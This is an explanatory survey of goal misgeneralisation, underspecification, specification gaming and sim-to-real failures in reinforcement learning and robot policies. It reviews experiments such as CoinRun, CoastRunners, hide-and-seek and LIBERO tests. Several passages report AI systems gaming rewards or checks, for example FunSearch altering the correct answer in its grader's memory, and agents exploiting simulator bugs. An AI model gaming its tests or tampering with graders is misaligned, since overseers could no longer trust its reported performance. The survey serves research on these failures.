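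The converse also covers slightly wrong models, for which small errors lead to proportionally small regret. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* appears to contradict this. It extends Skalse and colleagues' definition of hackable rewards to world models, calling a model *exploitable* if it ranks some pair of policies in the opposite order to reality. On large sets of policies, exploitation is essentially unavoidable for any model that ranks policies differently from the real environment. Even for finite sets, the conditions that guarantee an unhackable reward don't guarantee an unexploitable model.

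Both results can be true, because one limits the size of a loss and the other concerns only the order of two policies. A robot that practises in a slightly wrong simulator will prefer some policies that are worse in reality, though perhaps only slightly. But errors can accumulate as the robot plans further ahead. Under a looser definition that tolerates small reversals, the paper derives a planning horizon within which the robot is safe from exploitation. It also proves that every case of exploitation corresponds to a case of reward hacking, so a robot with a perfect reward and a faulty simulator can go wrong in the same way as one with a faulty reward.

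## Training experiments that separate ability from aim

A robot that carries bottles to the yellow frame and a robot that carries them to the bin behave identically as long as the frame surrounds the bin. The engineers could find out which one they have by moving the frame across the plant and watching where the bottles go. Some training experiments use the same method. Experimenters train a system where two explanations of its success predict the same behaviour, then test it where the predictions differ. They make sure that the reward is correct, which rules out specification gaming. If the system fails the test but still moves skilfully, they can argue that it kept its abilities and pursued the wrong aim.

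### The coin and the cheese

The best-known examples come from *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2022). One of them uses CoinRun, a simple video game in which a character starts at the left of a level, avoids enemies and obstacles, and earns 10 points for reaching a coin. The agent practised on 100,000 computer-generated levels. In these levels, the coin was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall, so going for the coin and going to the end earned the same points.

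When the experimenters put the coin somewhere else, the agent generally ignored it and went to the end of the level. They then trained more agents with the coin placed randomly in some of the levels. Doing this in just 2% of levels made the failure much rarer, and a larger share helped further. The 100,000 levels had already varied a great deal in their terrain and enemies, but the coin had always been at the end.

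An agent that runs right will sometimes hit a coin by accident. Langosco and colleagues estimated how often their agent would miss an invisible coin and found that it missed visible coins less often, so it was not completely indifferent to them. Shah and colleagues repeated the experiment with a different learning algorithm and averaged the results of ten training runs. Their agent scored almost the same with an invisible coin as with a visible one in the wrong place, which suggests it was not attracted to coins at all. A little variety in training was again enough to change this, as agents that trained with coins anywhere in the last fifth of the level went on to find coins anywhere in the level.

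Other tasks needed more varied training. In a second game from Langosco and colleagues, a mouse learned to find cheese that always lay in the top right corner of a maze. In new mazes it still went to that corner, wherever the cheese was. The experimenters retrained it with the cheese placed within progressively larger regions around the corner, and it kept relying on location until the region was quite large.

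In a variant, the mouse trained on a yellow diagonal line. When it then had to choose between a red line and a yellow gem, it chose the gem 89% of the time. This counts as a failure only if the designers wanted lines, and the training did not indicate whether shape or colour mattered.

A third game rewarded the agent for opening chests, each of which used up a key. Training had twice as many chests as keys, and the test reversed that ratio. In the test, the agent went out of its way to gather every key before opening the last chest, though it needed only half of them. Occasionally it spent the rest of the game trying to reach the pictures of keys in the corner of the screen, which showed how many it already had.

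### Following the wrong leader

Shah and colleagues' definition requires that the system could still do the intended task with at most a little tuning. In one of their examples, an agent in a simulated 3D world has to visit coloured spheres in the right order, which it doesn't know at the start. It gains reward for each correct sphere and loses reward for each wrong one. During training, an expert bot often visited the spheres in the right order and sometimes vanished partway through, so the agent learned to follow the bot and remember the route. The researchers then replaced the expert with an "anti-expert" that visited the spheres in a wrong order. The agent followed it around the obstacles and kept losing reward, although its own past reward was among its inputs. It would usually have earned 0 or 1 by standing still or moving at random.

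The same agent lost its ability when the researchers flipped its view upside down. It got stuck near the top of the map and did nothing coherent. This did less damage than when it competently followed the anti-expert.

In another case, an agent on a grid earned a point for each apple it collected and lost one whenever a monster caught it. It could also pick up shields, which destroyed monsters on contact but earned no points. Monsters were nearly always present during its 25-step training episodes, so shields were worth collecting. In 200-step tests, it often destroyed all the monsters and then kept collecting shields when it could have been collecting apples. By destroying the monsters, the agent itself had created conditions it had hardly seen in training.

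The agent's aim here was only partly wrong, since it still collected some apples. An agent trained in 100-step episodes, which were long enough for it to encounter a grid without monsters, behaved almost exactly like one trained on the full 200 steps.

Shah and colleagues built the monster grid and several of their other examples to produce this failure, and they acknowledge that such cases are weak evidence of how likely it is in practice. The agent that followed the anti-expert is better evidence because it already existed. To measure the rate, they suggest varying features that stay fixed during training and counting how many cause the failure.

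### Habit, aim or missing ability

The behavior in these experiments may not involve goals. A network might need only a habit of pressing right and jumping when something is in the way to reach the end of a CoinRun level.

Langosco and colleagues' agent had two learned parts, an actor that chose moves and a critic that estimated future reward. The critic's estimates were much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere, and the presence of the coin made no discernible difference to them. When the experimenters made the end wall passable, the critic's estimate peaked just before the wall, but the actor ran straight through it all 114 times that it got there. This rules out "go to the wall" as a description of the actor's aim and leaves "move right". But a habit of pressing right would have produced the same result, so the sceptic's objection still stands. The agent also may not have had a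 single aim, since the actor and the critic had learned different substitutes for the coin.

The maze is better evidence because the route to the corner differs from maze to maze and may lead away from the corner for a while, so no fixed series of moves would get the mouse there.

Shah and colleagues gave Gopher, a language model with 280 billion parameters, ten worked arithmetic examples, each with exactly two unknowns whose values the model was supposed to ask for. When they gave it 6 + 2, it asked "What's 6?" before answering 8. They describe the unintended goal as asking at least one question before answering. "Habit" seems just as good a word, and their definition doesn't distinguish habits from goals, because it counts any task that the behaviour performs well as a goal.

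Langosco and colleagues try to distinguish goal-directed behaviour from rule-following with a calculation on a small grid. They compare how probable a path would be if an agent were heading for a particular square with how probable it would be if a fixed rule chose each move from whatever lay directly ahead. For a path to the goal's former location, the calculation gave a probability of 0.9999 that a goal-directed agent had produced it. For a path that wandered at random until it met one memorised route, the probability was 0.07.

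The method works on these examples, but Langosco and colleagues scripted the paths, so the result is not direct evidence about the CoinRun agent. The competing rules were also very simple. A lookup table with a move for every square would lead to the old goal from anywhere, but many people would still call it a habit. Langosco and colleagues acknowledge that the calculation quickly becomes intractable in large environments.

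It can be hard to tell a wrong aim from a missing ability. Langosco and colleagues suggest that an agent might not recognise a coin in an unfamiliar place, which sounds more like a fault of perception. Their 2% result shows that agents easily learn to find such coins when they encounter them throughout training, but not that an agent that had only seen coins at the end of a level already had most of the ability it needed.

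The anti-expert case has a similar gap. Shah and colleagues say the agent can move around its world and imitate another agent. But when its partner is misleading, the intended task also requires working out the correct order by trial and error, which neither ability covers.

Further training could settle whether the agent already had the ability to reach coins anywhere in a level. Experimenters would take the agent that had only seen coins at the end, train it briefly on levels with coins elsewhere, and compare how many levels it and an untrained agent needed to learn to reach them. If it needed a few dozen and the untrained agent needed thousands, it already had most of the ability but the wrong aim. If the numbers were close, "goal misgeneralisation" would be the wrong name for the failure.

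Testing whether an agent has a goal or only a habit requires a situation where its usual movements no longer lead to the supposed goal. One could build CoinRun levels where the only route to the right-hand end first goes a long way left. An agent aiming for the end would take the detour, while one with a habit of pressing right would get stuck. An agent trained with randomly placed coins could serve as a control, to check that a network can take such detours. The same kind of test would suit robot policies, some of which replay a memorised motion after the object has moved.

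So far, these experiments provide good evidence for goal misgeneralisation as a description of behaviour, with the strongest evidence coming from the maze. They don't show that any of the networks contains a goal that it plans to reach, and neither paper claims they do. Langosco and colleagues say explicitly that their work doesn't demonstrate this kind of learned search.

### Identical training, different models

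Langosco and colleagues found the same wrong behaviour in every training run, whatever the *random seed*. The seed is the number that fixes the chance elements of training, such as a network's starting values. In other systems, the seed determines which rule the network learns. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) call a training procedure *underspecified* if it can return many models that do equally well on ordinary test data. This causes problems when those models behave differently under other conditions.

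They give a simple example from epidemiology. Early in an epidemic, when nearly everyone is still susceptible, infections grow at the rate β − 1/*D*, where β is the number of people an infected person infects per day and *D* is the number of days the infection lasts. Suppose the early data show growth of 0.2 per day. Then β = 0.3 with *D* = 10 and β = 0.7 with *D* = 2 both fit perfectly. But in the standard model, the first pair implies that about 30% of the population will be infected at the peak, and the second under 5%. Since the early data can't distinguish the two pairs, the forecast depends on where the fitting procedure happened to start.

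D'Amour and colleagues looked for the same problem in image recognition by training 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, that differed only in their seeds. They also tuned 30 copies of BiT, a larger model already trained on a much bigger collection of images, varying only the random start of the tuning. They then gave both groups *stress tests*, which deliberately change the conditions. The table gives average accuracy, with the standard deviation between copies in brackets.

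| Test images | ResNet-50 | BiT |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary photographs | 75.9% (0.1) | 86.2% (0.1) |
| Pixelated | 19.7% (2.4) | 55.5% (0.8) |
| Altered contrast | 9.1% (0.8) | 46.2% (1.9) |
| Altered brightness | 60.7% (0.3) | 72.3% (0.2) |
| Familiar objects in unusual settings | 25.9% (0.2) | 52.0% (0.5) |

The ResNet-50 copies' scores varied over twenty times as much on pixelated images as on ordinary ones. A copy's ordinary score did not help predict its score on the altered images, since the correlations were too weak to distinguish from zero. Still, pixelation lowered the average copy's score by 56 points, and the differences between seeds were small compared with that drop, so most of the damage was common to all the copies.

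The random seed mattered more in a study of gender stereotypes. D'Amour and colleagues trained 100 versions of the language model BERT with different seeds and had them score how similar two sentences were. Every version's scores correlated well with human scores, at between 0.87 and 0.90. But when the sentences mentioned professions, some versions relied far more than others on whether men or women usually do the job. The correlation between a version's gender associations and US employment figures ranged from 0.3 to 0.7.

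They found the same pattern in a system that detects eye disease in retinal photographs. Ten copies varied more on images from a camera type absent from training than on the standard test.

A developer can check for this problem with few resources by training several copies of a model and comparing them under stress. But the check only finds differences between copies, so it would have missed the failure in CoinRun, where all the agents ran past the coin.

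### When ordinary accuracy predicts the rest

In *Accuracy on the Line* (2021), Miller, Taori and colleagues present the main evidence that a good score in training conditions can be a useful guide to performance elsewhere, contrary to how it has looked so far. They trained more than 3,000 models, from simple statistical methods to large neural networks, and plotted each model's accuracy in familiar conditions against its accuracy in changed ones. On many datasets, the points lay almost exactly on a line.

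For 1,060 models trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, a straight line relating accuracy on the original test images to accuracy on a newly collected set of similar pictures explained 99.7% of the variation in the new accuracy. A similar line for satellite images explained 98.4% of the variation in accuracy on images from later years. Accuracy usually fell in the new conditions, but by a predictable amount, and the models kept nearly the same ranking. This regularity does not follow from the error bound of Ben-David and colleagues.

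Miller and colleagues offer a simple model of why this happens. Two classes of data form round, bell-shaped clouds. The shift changes the distance between the clouds by a factor α and their spread by a factor γ, and also pushes their centres in a random direction. With enough dimensions, a random direction is almost certain to be nearly irrelevant to any linear classifier trained beforehand, so all of them follow the same rule,

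Φ⁻¹(new accuracy) ≈ (α/γ) × Φ⁻¹(old accuracy).

Φ⁻¹ converts an accuracy into standard deviations on a bell curve, so 84.1% becomes 1 and 97.7% becomes 2. If α/γ is 0.7, a classifier with 97.7% accuracy falls to about 92%, and one with 84.1% falls to about 76%.

The argument holds only if the direction of the shift is unrelated to what the classifiers rely on. Miller and colleagues note that the relation can break down if an adversary who knows the models chooses the direction. Moving the coin was a similar choice, because it broke the coincidence that an agent was likely to exploit. The line is also consistent with the results on random seeds. Miller and colleagues compared models over a wide range of accuracy, whereas the 50 copies of ResNet-50 were nearly tied. A trend across the whole range is little help in ranking models at one point on it.

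There were already exceptions in 2021. Among models that were 95% accurate on slides of breast cancer tissue from familiar hospitals, accuracy at a new hospital ranged from about 50%, no better than guessing, to 95%. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (Sanyal, Hu and colleagues, 2024) showed that noisy data combined with irrelevant features can be enough to reverse the relation, so that models that do better in familiar conditions do worse in new ones.

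More recent work suggests that averages have hidden many such reversals. In *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained 1,800 models to say whether a chest X-ray showed anything abnormal, then tested them on scans from a hospital system not used in training. Across all the new scans, the models' accuracy in familiar conditions had a correlation of 0.86 with their accuracy in new ones. But on 55,000 of those scans, about 77%, the correlation was −0.60.

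Three quarters of the data can go against the overall trend. Suppose model B does better than model A in familiar conditions, and both then read 100 new scans. On 75 of them, A gets 60 right and B gets 57. On the other 25, A gets 10 right and B gets 20. Overall, B gets 77 right and A gets 70, even though B does worse on the group of 75.

Salaudeen and colleagues found these subsets with an algorithm that searched for images with the most negative correlation. Several checks count against the possibility that such a search would find some in any large dataset. The correlation stayed negative for models not used in the search, including models with a different kind of architecture, though it was weaker for those. The images that models most often got wrong showed almost no correlation, so the search had not just picked out hard cases. The search also found little in some datasets, such as a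 set of sketches in which only about 250 of 3,929 images showed a clear reversal.

A hospital could not use this method before buying a system, however, because the search needs correct answers for the new scans. Methods for predicting performance on data that differs from the training data don't solve this problem. *ODP-Bench* (2025), which compared such methods, found that they fail on groups of data in which a misleading feature is strongly correlated with the answer, though they worked reasonably well on groups without such a correlation.

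### Remedies and their cost

Varied training fixed the coin and monster failures, but it can have drawbacks in messier tasks. *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025) tuned two models that answer questions about images, using increasing numbers of examples with misleading coincidences. Both models got better at resisting new kinds of coincidence but worse on ordinary images, perhaps because some of their original score had come from shortcuts.

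Another approach is invariant risk minimisation, which trains a model on data from several environments and favours features that predict the answer in the same way in all of them. *Disentangling Spurious Correlations* (2026) compared it with standard training on nine text-classification problems with built-in shortcuts. The invariant models scored between 6.9 and 58.1 percentage points higher on all nine problems when the shortcut pointed to the wrong answer in the test, but between 2.2 and 11.7 points lower on all nine when the test data resembled the training data.

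A developer who chose between the two models by ordinary accuracy would therefore pick the more fragile one every time. But invariant training is best suited to cases where the shortcut is reversed. Salaudeen and colleagues note that several studies using the field's standard benchmarks have found that no method of this family consistently beats ordinary training.

These remedies all assume that the reward or the labels are correct. *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld* (Osei, 2026) studies a case where the reward is wrong. A simulated cleaner earns reward for each square that a sensor doesn't register as dirty, and it can either carry dirt to a bin or cover it with a rug. It learned to cover two patches and carried none to the bin. The cleaner scored well on its reward, whereas the CoinRun agent scored badly on its own once the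 coin had moved. This difference is a practical way to tell specification gaming from goal misgeneralisation.

Osei then penalised the cleaner for covering dirt and for holding undelivered dirt at the end. The retrained agent covered no dirt and delivered two of the four patches. Osei concludes that the penalty eliminated the gaming, but according to the paper's own tally, the agent finished holding a piece of dirt, which Osei counts as one of the two exploits.

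The evidence is also limited to one fixed layout and one final run per agent, and some of the figures conflict. Both agents start from the same layout and end with the same sensor score, yet their reported gains are 2 and 3. The designer had to know the exploits in advance, and half of every training batch came from demonstrations of honest cleaning. In an earlier version, new experience overwrote those demonstrations and the agent's real performance fell back towards the unpenalised cleaner's, so the penalty alone was probably not enough.

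## Case reports from games, simulators and robot laboratories

Osei designed the cleaning world to study specification gaming, but most of the well-known cases came about by accident, when researchers wanted a system to learn something else. For years they circulated mainly as funny stories. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) contains 32 of them from people who work with evolutionary algorithms. Krakovna's list, begun the same year, also covers other kinds of learning. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) is a collection of 26 cases from across machine learning. The scientists involved recounted 16 of these first-hand, and the rest come from papers, interviews and blog posts.

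Dharna and colleagues sort the failures into two overlapping groups. In the first, the reward is faulty, and an agent can earn it within the rules without doing what the designers wanted. In the second, the reward is reasonable, but a bug or missing constraint in the environment lets the agent get around the challenge. The first kind usually calls for a new reward and the second for changes to the environment.

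### Faulty rewards

The best-known case comes from OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016). The company was training agents on CoastRunners, a boat-racing game, and wanted them to finish quickly and ahead of the other boats. The game gives points only for hitting targets along the route, not for progress around the course. OpenAI used the score as the reward, assuming it would reflect how well the boat raced.

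The agent found a lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and knock over three targets, timing each lap to hit them just after they reappeared. It caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, but on average it scored 20% more than human players.

OpenAI didn't report a fix, but suggested that an agent could imitate human players, learn from people's feedback, or train on many similar games and infer that finishing usually matters. Dharna and colleagues add that the agent would probably not have learned to circle if the course had had no lagoon or the targets had been elsewhere. A designer therefore can't judge a reward without also looking at the environment.

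Human feedback can fail too. In a 2017 experiment, researchers wanted a simulated robot hand to grasp an object. They showed a person pairs of short video clips, asked which came closer to the goal, and inferred a reward from the answers rather than writing one themselves. The person saw the scene from only one angle, and the agent learned to place the hand between the camera and the object so that the hand seemed to be holding it. The researchers solved this by adding visual cues that made depth easier to judge, but the reward still depended on what a person could see on a screen.

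### Faulty environments

In *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues, 2019), two teams of agents played hide-and-seek in a simulated playground with movable boxes, ramps and walls. At each moment, the hiders earned 1 point if all of them were out of sight and lost 1 if a seeker could see any of them. The seekers' reward was the reverse. The researchers hoped that competition would lead the agents to use the objects as tools.

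According to Dharna and colleagues, the playground at first had no edges. The hiders had a head start, so they picked up a wall and ran backwards forever, holding it between themselves and the seekers. The researchers then enclosed the playground and added a penalty for going too far outside it.

The agents then developed the kind of strategies the researchers wanted. After about 25 million games, the hiders were building shelters out of boxes. After another 75 million, the seekers were using ramps to get in, and 10 million games later the hiders had learned to drag the ramps to the edge of the playground and lock them there.

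Baker and colleagues thought this would be the last stage. But after a total of 380 million games, the seekers were climbing a locked ramp onto a box and riding the box to the shelter. The simulator let agents push themselves along even when they weren't touching the ground, so an agent standing on a box could grip it and move it too. The hiders also found an error in the physics that let them force a ramp through the wall and out of the game by pushing it into a corner at the right angle.

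The hiders countered box-riding by learning to lock every box before building a shelter, though small teams often ran out of time. Baker and colleagues count box-riding as one of six stages of increasingly sophisticated play, whereas Dharna and colleagues list it as an exploit. Both descriptions are fair, because the seekers pursued the goal they were rewarded for but used a method that would be impossible in a real playground.

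The early hide-and-seek failure also shows why the boundary between faulty rewards and faulty environments is fuzzy. One can blame the lack of walls in the environment or the lack of a penalty for running away in the reward, and the researchers changed both. Dharna and colleagues classify the case as a faulty environment but say it could easily have gone in the other group. Their classification depends partly on which repair the researchers chose, so the number of cases in each group would partly reflect those choices.

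In a third case, researchers removed a rule from a standard test in which a simulated humanoid has to move forward as fast as it can. The rule ends the trial if the humanoid's torso drops below a certain height, which saves computing time. It also makes learning easier, because otherwise ten seconds of good walking might count for little after a long spell of thrashing on the floor.

Batra and colleagues wanted to find as many different gaits as possible, classified by the share of time each foot touched the ground. They assumed that a gait in which neither foot touched the ground was impossible. When they removed the height limit to see what would happen, the humanoid fell over at once and slid forward on its hips, with its torso and hands in the air and its feet hardly touching the ground.

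They had invited odd gaits, so this was hardly a failure, and they report no fix. But anyone who wanted walking would have needed the limit or something like it, because a reward for speed doesn't require using feet. Lehman and colleagues describe a similar result from an evolutionary algorithm. When researchers looked for a gait in which a six-legged robot never put a foot down, the simulated robot flipped over and walked on its elbows.

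### Policies that rely on a simulator's errors

A simulator can be a neural network that has learned to predict what happens next. In *World Models*, Ha and Schmidhuber (2018) built one for a version of the video game Doom in which the player has to dodge monsters' fireballs. The network learned from 10,000 games played at random. They then trained a small controller entirely inside this simulated game to survive as long as possible.

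In early experiments, the controller learned to move in ways that stopped the simulated monsters from firing or made fireballs vanish as they formed. Neither trick works in the real game. The controller found such tricks more easily because it could read the simulator's internal memory, which no player of the real game can do.

Ha and Schmidhuber addressed the problem by making the simulator more random. They trained controllers at several levels of randomness and tested each in the real game. The scores are average survival times in game steps, with a maximum of 2,100.

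| Randomness | Score in the learned simulator | Score in the real game |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2,086 | 193 |
| 0.50 | 2,060 | 196 |
| 1.00 | 1,145 | 868 |
| 1.15 | 918 | 1,092 |
| 1.30 | 732 | 753 |

Moving at random scored 210 in the real game, so the controllers with almost perfect scores in the simulator had learned nothing useful for it. At the lowest randomness setting, the simulated monsters never fired, so the controller could not learn to dodge fireballs. More randomness brought the fireballs back and made exploits of the simulator's flaws less reliable, but too much made the game too hard to learn. Ha and Schmidhuber could identify the best setting, 1.15, only by testing controllers in the real game.

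A policy that relies on a physics simulator's errors fails on a physical robot. Every simulator has errors, and many of them would hardly affect a policy chosen at random. But training favours whatever scores best, and some policies score well because of an error. Training therefore steers the policy towards the situations that the simulator gets wrong. Those errors are absent on a real robot, and the policy may never have learned the skill needed to score well without them.

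Lehman and colleagues describe simulated soft robots that evolved to move across the ground. To save computing time, the simulator took larger time steps when a robot had fewer cells, and the robots evolved to have only a few. In one large step, a robot's lowest cells could sink into the ground before the simulator detected the collision and pushed them back up. The robots vibrated across the floor using these pushes, which a physical copy would not have received. The researchers responded by increasing the damping on contact with the ground, raising the minimum robot size and changing how the simulator set its time steps.

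In another of their cases, Robert Feldt wanted software that would brake aircraft gently as they landed on a carrier, and the score rewarded low forces on the aircraft and pilot. The search quickly found solutions with nearly perfect scores. They applied a force that could have been deadly in a real landing, but it was so large that the number overflowed the computer's memory and registered as zero.

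Kadian, Truong and colleagues (2019), in *Sim2Real Predictivity*, tested a simulator exploit on a physical robot. They trained nine agents to find their way through simulated buildings, then scanned a real room and ran the same trials in the room and in its digital copy. When an agent hit a wall in the simulator, it slid along it, as characters do in many video games. Agents had learned to use this sliding to take shortcuts, sometimes along paths that appeared to go through walls. The real robot could not do this because it stopped whenever it touched something.

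With sliding on, nearly all the agents succeeded almost every time in the simulator, but their success rates on the robot varied widely. The correlation between the two was 0.18. The researchers then adjusted the test simulator without retraining the agents. Turning sliding off and removing random error from the agents' movements raised the correlation to 0.844. The researchers chose these settings from 22 combinations using the same nine agents, so the simulator might be worse at predicting how well new agents would do on the robot.

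In Kadian and colleagues' tests on a real robot, the three agents that had trained with sliding averaged 0.61 on a scale from 0 to 1 that combines success with the directness of the route. The six that had trained without sliding averaged 0.55, but they had also trained with random errors in their movements, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of sliding. These results are less dramatic than the paper's statement that policies that exploit sliding "fail disastrously in the real world".

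The real room was also simple, with a few cardboard obstacles. In simulated scans of furnished buildings, turning off sliding cut the average score of the three agents from 0.61 to 0.34, and of the other six from 0.63 to 0.46. So the experiment is strong evidence that an exploitable simulator gives misleading scores, but weaker evidence about how much the exploit harms a robot, which seems to depend on how often the robot would run into things.

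*Developing AI Agents with Simulated Data* (2026) notes that simulators often leave out friction, changes in light and sensor delays. A system trained in one can inherit those gaps. *A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* (2026) examines simulators for testing robots that follow written instructions. It finds that how well a simulator predicts real results depends mainly on its overall realism. In one simulator, changing the object the robots had to pick up altered their scores but did not reverse their ranking.

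Training on real hardware avoids simulator errors, but a system can still come to depend on incidental features of its surroundings. Dharna and colleagues describe an experiment in which Bird and Layzell used an evolutionary algorithm to design a circuit that would produce a steady 25 kHz signal. The best circuits scored almost perfectly by acting as radios, picking up signals from nearby computers and amplifying them. The score rewarded any strong output that looked stable for two milliseconds. These circuits would presumably fail in a room without those computers.

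### Why the collections cannot give a rate

A single good report is enough to prove that a failure can happen, and it can often establish the mechanism too, particularly when researchers fix the suspected fault and the behaviour disappears. Sometimes the cause stays unknown. In one of Dharna and colleagues' cases, an algorithm meant to challenge two agents fairly seemed to help one and hinder the other, and the researchers never fully worked out how it told them apart.

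The reports can't show how common such failures are. Lehman and colleagues used mailing lists to ask for stories, received 90 submissions and chose a set they call "greatest hits". People are unlikely to submit a story about a robot that learned to walk as planned. If researchers ran a million training experiments, a striking failure in one of every ten thousand would produce 100 stories and one in every hundred would produce 10,000, but a collection of 26 could look the same in either case.

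Collections also have the opposite bias. They miss many failures because researchers usually fix the bug, rerun the experiment and publish only the final version. Lehman and colleagues suggest surveying researchers about how often they are surprised. This would help with both problems but would still rely on memory.

The collections overlap, so combining them wouldn't help much in estimating how often specification gaming occurs. Lehman and Clune worked on both papers, Krakovna is an author of the newer one, and cases such as the boat race appear in more than one place. Skalse and colleagues' theorem on hackable proxies doesn't give a rate either, since a model may never learn the hack during training. Researchers have to measure the rate directly, as some have done with general-purpose models.

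Dharna and colleagues conclude that unexpected behaviour is common in modern AI. Their cases support the narrower claim that it isn't limited to one method. Evolution and reinforcement learning both produced robots that moved without using their feet, and other cases involve image generators and language models.

The collection also suggests that an environment may have a loophole even if nobody has found one. In the dungeon game NetHack, Klissarov and colleagues rewarded an agent for reaching a character called the Oracle, several levels down. The agent succeeded 40% of the time, far more often than expected, but without leaving the first level. It killed and ate a hallucinogenic yellow mould, which made nearby monsters take on random appearances, often including the Oracle's. The reward function counted this as success. Earlier algorithms had trained in the same environment without finding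 the trick, and the researchers suspect theirs found it because it explored more effectively.

### Useful surprises

The same kind of search has produced results that people value. In 2014 the physicist Mario Krenn wrote a program that assembled virtual optics experiments from standard laboratory parts to find arrangements that produced complex entanglement, a quantum link between particles. Krenn gave it two crystals, each able to produce a pair of photons with three linked states. He assumed that these allowed at most 3 × 3 = 9 dimensions of entanglement, but the program found an arrangement with 10.

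A result that beats a supposed limit looks a lot like a bug, and a bug had produced Feldt's perfect aircraft landings. Krenn spent several days discussing the result with his supervisor, Anton Zeilinger. They found that the program had rediscovered a technique from the early 1990s that Krenn hadn't known about, in which it is undetermined which crystal the photons came from. The physicists extended the technique to other cases and found a link between quantum optics and graph theory that they now use to design experiments.

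FunSearch, a Google DeepMind system, has produced both discoveries and cheats. It uses a language model to write programs and an automatic grader to score them. It found new solutions to the cap set problem, which asks for the largest set of points in a high-dimensional grid with no three on a line. These led to the biggest improvement in the problem's lower bound in 20 years. FunSearch also produced a program that located the correct answer in the grader's memory and altered it to make it easier to match.

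Dharna and colleagues argue that researchers can make the discoveries safely if they define the objective well, check results rigorously and keep human experts involved. Checking is easier in mathematics, where a computer can test whether three points lie on a line, than in a task such as grasping, where a person judged the result by looking at a screen.

A single solution can also be both a discovery and a mistake. DeepMind worked with physicists in Lausanne to train a controller for the magnetic coils that hold the plasma in a fusion reactor. The controller kept the plasma stable for two seconds, which the physicists had thought impossible, partly by using coils meant for another purpose in a way that put heavy mechanical strain on the machine. The physicists agreed that this was a new control strategy and asked the DeepMind team not to use it again. The team removed the controller's access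 to those coils and retrained it, and the new version controlled the plasma without the strain.

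## Robot policies tested under altered conditions

The plasma controller and the simulated walkers learned from a reward. Most recent policies for handling everyday objects learn by imitation instead, so they have no reward to exploit during training. They can still score very well on a test without the ability it seems to measure.

### Learning from demonstrations

A *vision-language-action model* takes camera images and a written instruction, such as "pick up the salad dressing and place it in the basket", and outputs movements for a robot. Developers usually start with a model already trained on a large collection of images and text, and add a part that produces movements. People then steer a robot through the task by remote control while a computer records the camera images and the robot's movements. Training makes the model more likely to output the recorded movements when given the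 same images and instruction.

Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *APT*, give the standard objective as minimising

−E[log π(*a* | *v*, ℓ)],

where *v* is what the cameras show, ℓ is the instruction, *a* is the demonstrator's movement, and E is the average over the recorded data. If the model gives the recorded movement a probability of 0.5, that moment adds 0.69 to the sum being averaged. At a probability of 0.9 it adds only 0.11. Nothing in the formula depends on whether the salad dressing reaches the basket.

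This objective can teach a model to disregard its instructions. A 20-second demonstration filmed at 25 frames per second contains 500 pairs of pictures and movements, but only one sentence. Xu and colleagues split the policy into two factors:

π(*a* | *v*, ℓ) ∝ π(*a* | *v*) × p(ℓ | *v*, *a*).

The first factor is how likely a movement is in a given scene, whatever the instruction. The second is how likely the instruction is, given the scene and the movement. If each scene in the demonstrations comes with only one instruction, the second factor is always 1, and a model that uses only the pictures fits the data perfectly.

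LIBERO, the most widely used simulated test for these models, has four suites of ten tasks each, covering spatial relations, different objects, different goals and longer sequences of steps. Evaluators normally run each task 50 times. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) point out in *LIBERO-PRO* that the test tasks have the same instructions, objects, surroundings and success rules as the training tasks. Only the objects' starting positions differ, by amounts too small to see.

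### Repeating a memorised motion

In October 2025, Zhou and colleagues published a version of LIBERO with larger changes. They altered the objects' colour, texture or size, moved the objects, reworded the instructions, changed the tasks, or changed the background and lighting. They tested the open-source model OpenVLA and two models from the company Physical Intelligence, π0 and π0.5.

The robot policies OpenVLA, π0 and π0.5 had reported success rates of over 90% on the standard test. When the objects were moved or the task was changed, OpenVLA and π0 fell to zero, even though the new tasks reused parts of the training tasks. π0.5 still succeeded in 38% of trials on one suite after the objects were moved, a difference between the models that did not show in the standard scores.

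Zhou and colleagues also measured how far an object could be moved before the models failed. For OpenVLA and π0, success dropped to zero once the object was more than 0.2 units from its usual place, in the simulator's coordinates. π0.5 still succeeded sometimes at up to about 0.4 units, but not beyond that. The arm tended to go to where the object had been in the demonstrations.

Other trials showed more clearly what the models had learned. When alphabet soup stood in the salad dressing's place, the robot grasped the soup. When the researchers removed the salad dressing and left its usual spot empty, the robot still reached there and grasped at the air. Replacing the instruction with "fdsgfdsgsd" or "xxx" barely changed the robot's motion. A model that could separately put a bowl on a stove and turn the stove on consistently failed when given a single instruction to do both.

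These trials are illustrations from a few tasks, so they don't establish how common each behaviour is. The paper is also inconsistent about rewording, since the introduction describes severe sensitivity to small paraphrases and the results describe apparent stability. The altered tasks were possible, though, as a later model from Xu and colleagues succeeded on the spatial suite in 62% of trials when the objects had moved and in 62% when the instruction named a different object.

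These failures are better described as memorisation than as specification gaming. LIBERO's success rule checks whether the task has been done, so a robot that grasps at the air fails. On the standard test, the models did put the salad dressing in the basket. They had learned a shortcut, which was to rely on an object's usual position, because in the demonstrations that position predicted the right movement about as well as the sight of the object did.

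The standard test cannot distinguish a model that looks for the bottle from one that repeats a stored motion. Moving the bottle reveals the difference, much as moving the coin did in CoinRun. But the CoinRun agent still reached the end of the level, while a robot that closes its gripper on nothing has achieved no recognisable goal, so its failure looks more like a habit than a wrong aim.

### Seven kinds of change

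*LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) introduced a much larger test, with 10,030 altered tasks. The alterations changed the object layout, camera viewpoint, robot's starting pose, instruction wording, lighting, background textures and image noise, but not the task itself.

Two groups have since used this test on newer models. In September 2026, Yin, Xu and colleagues (*SimpleMemVLA*) tested their own model, which can use about a minute of past video as memory. In October 2026, Ma, Chen and colleagues (*RoboSeed*) tested a version of a model called ABot-M0. Neither group trained on the altered tasks. The table gives success rates in per cent, with the three older models first.

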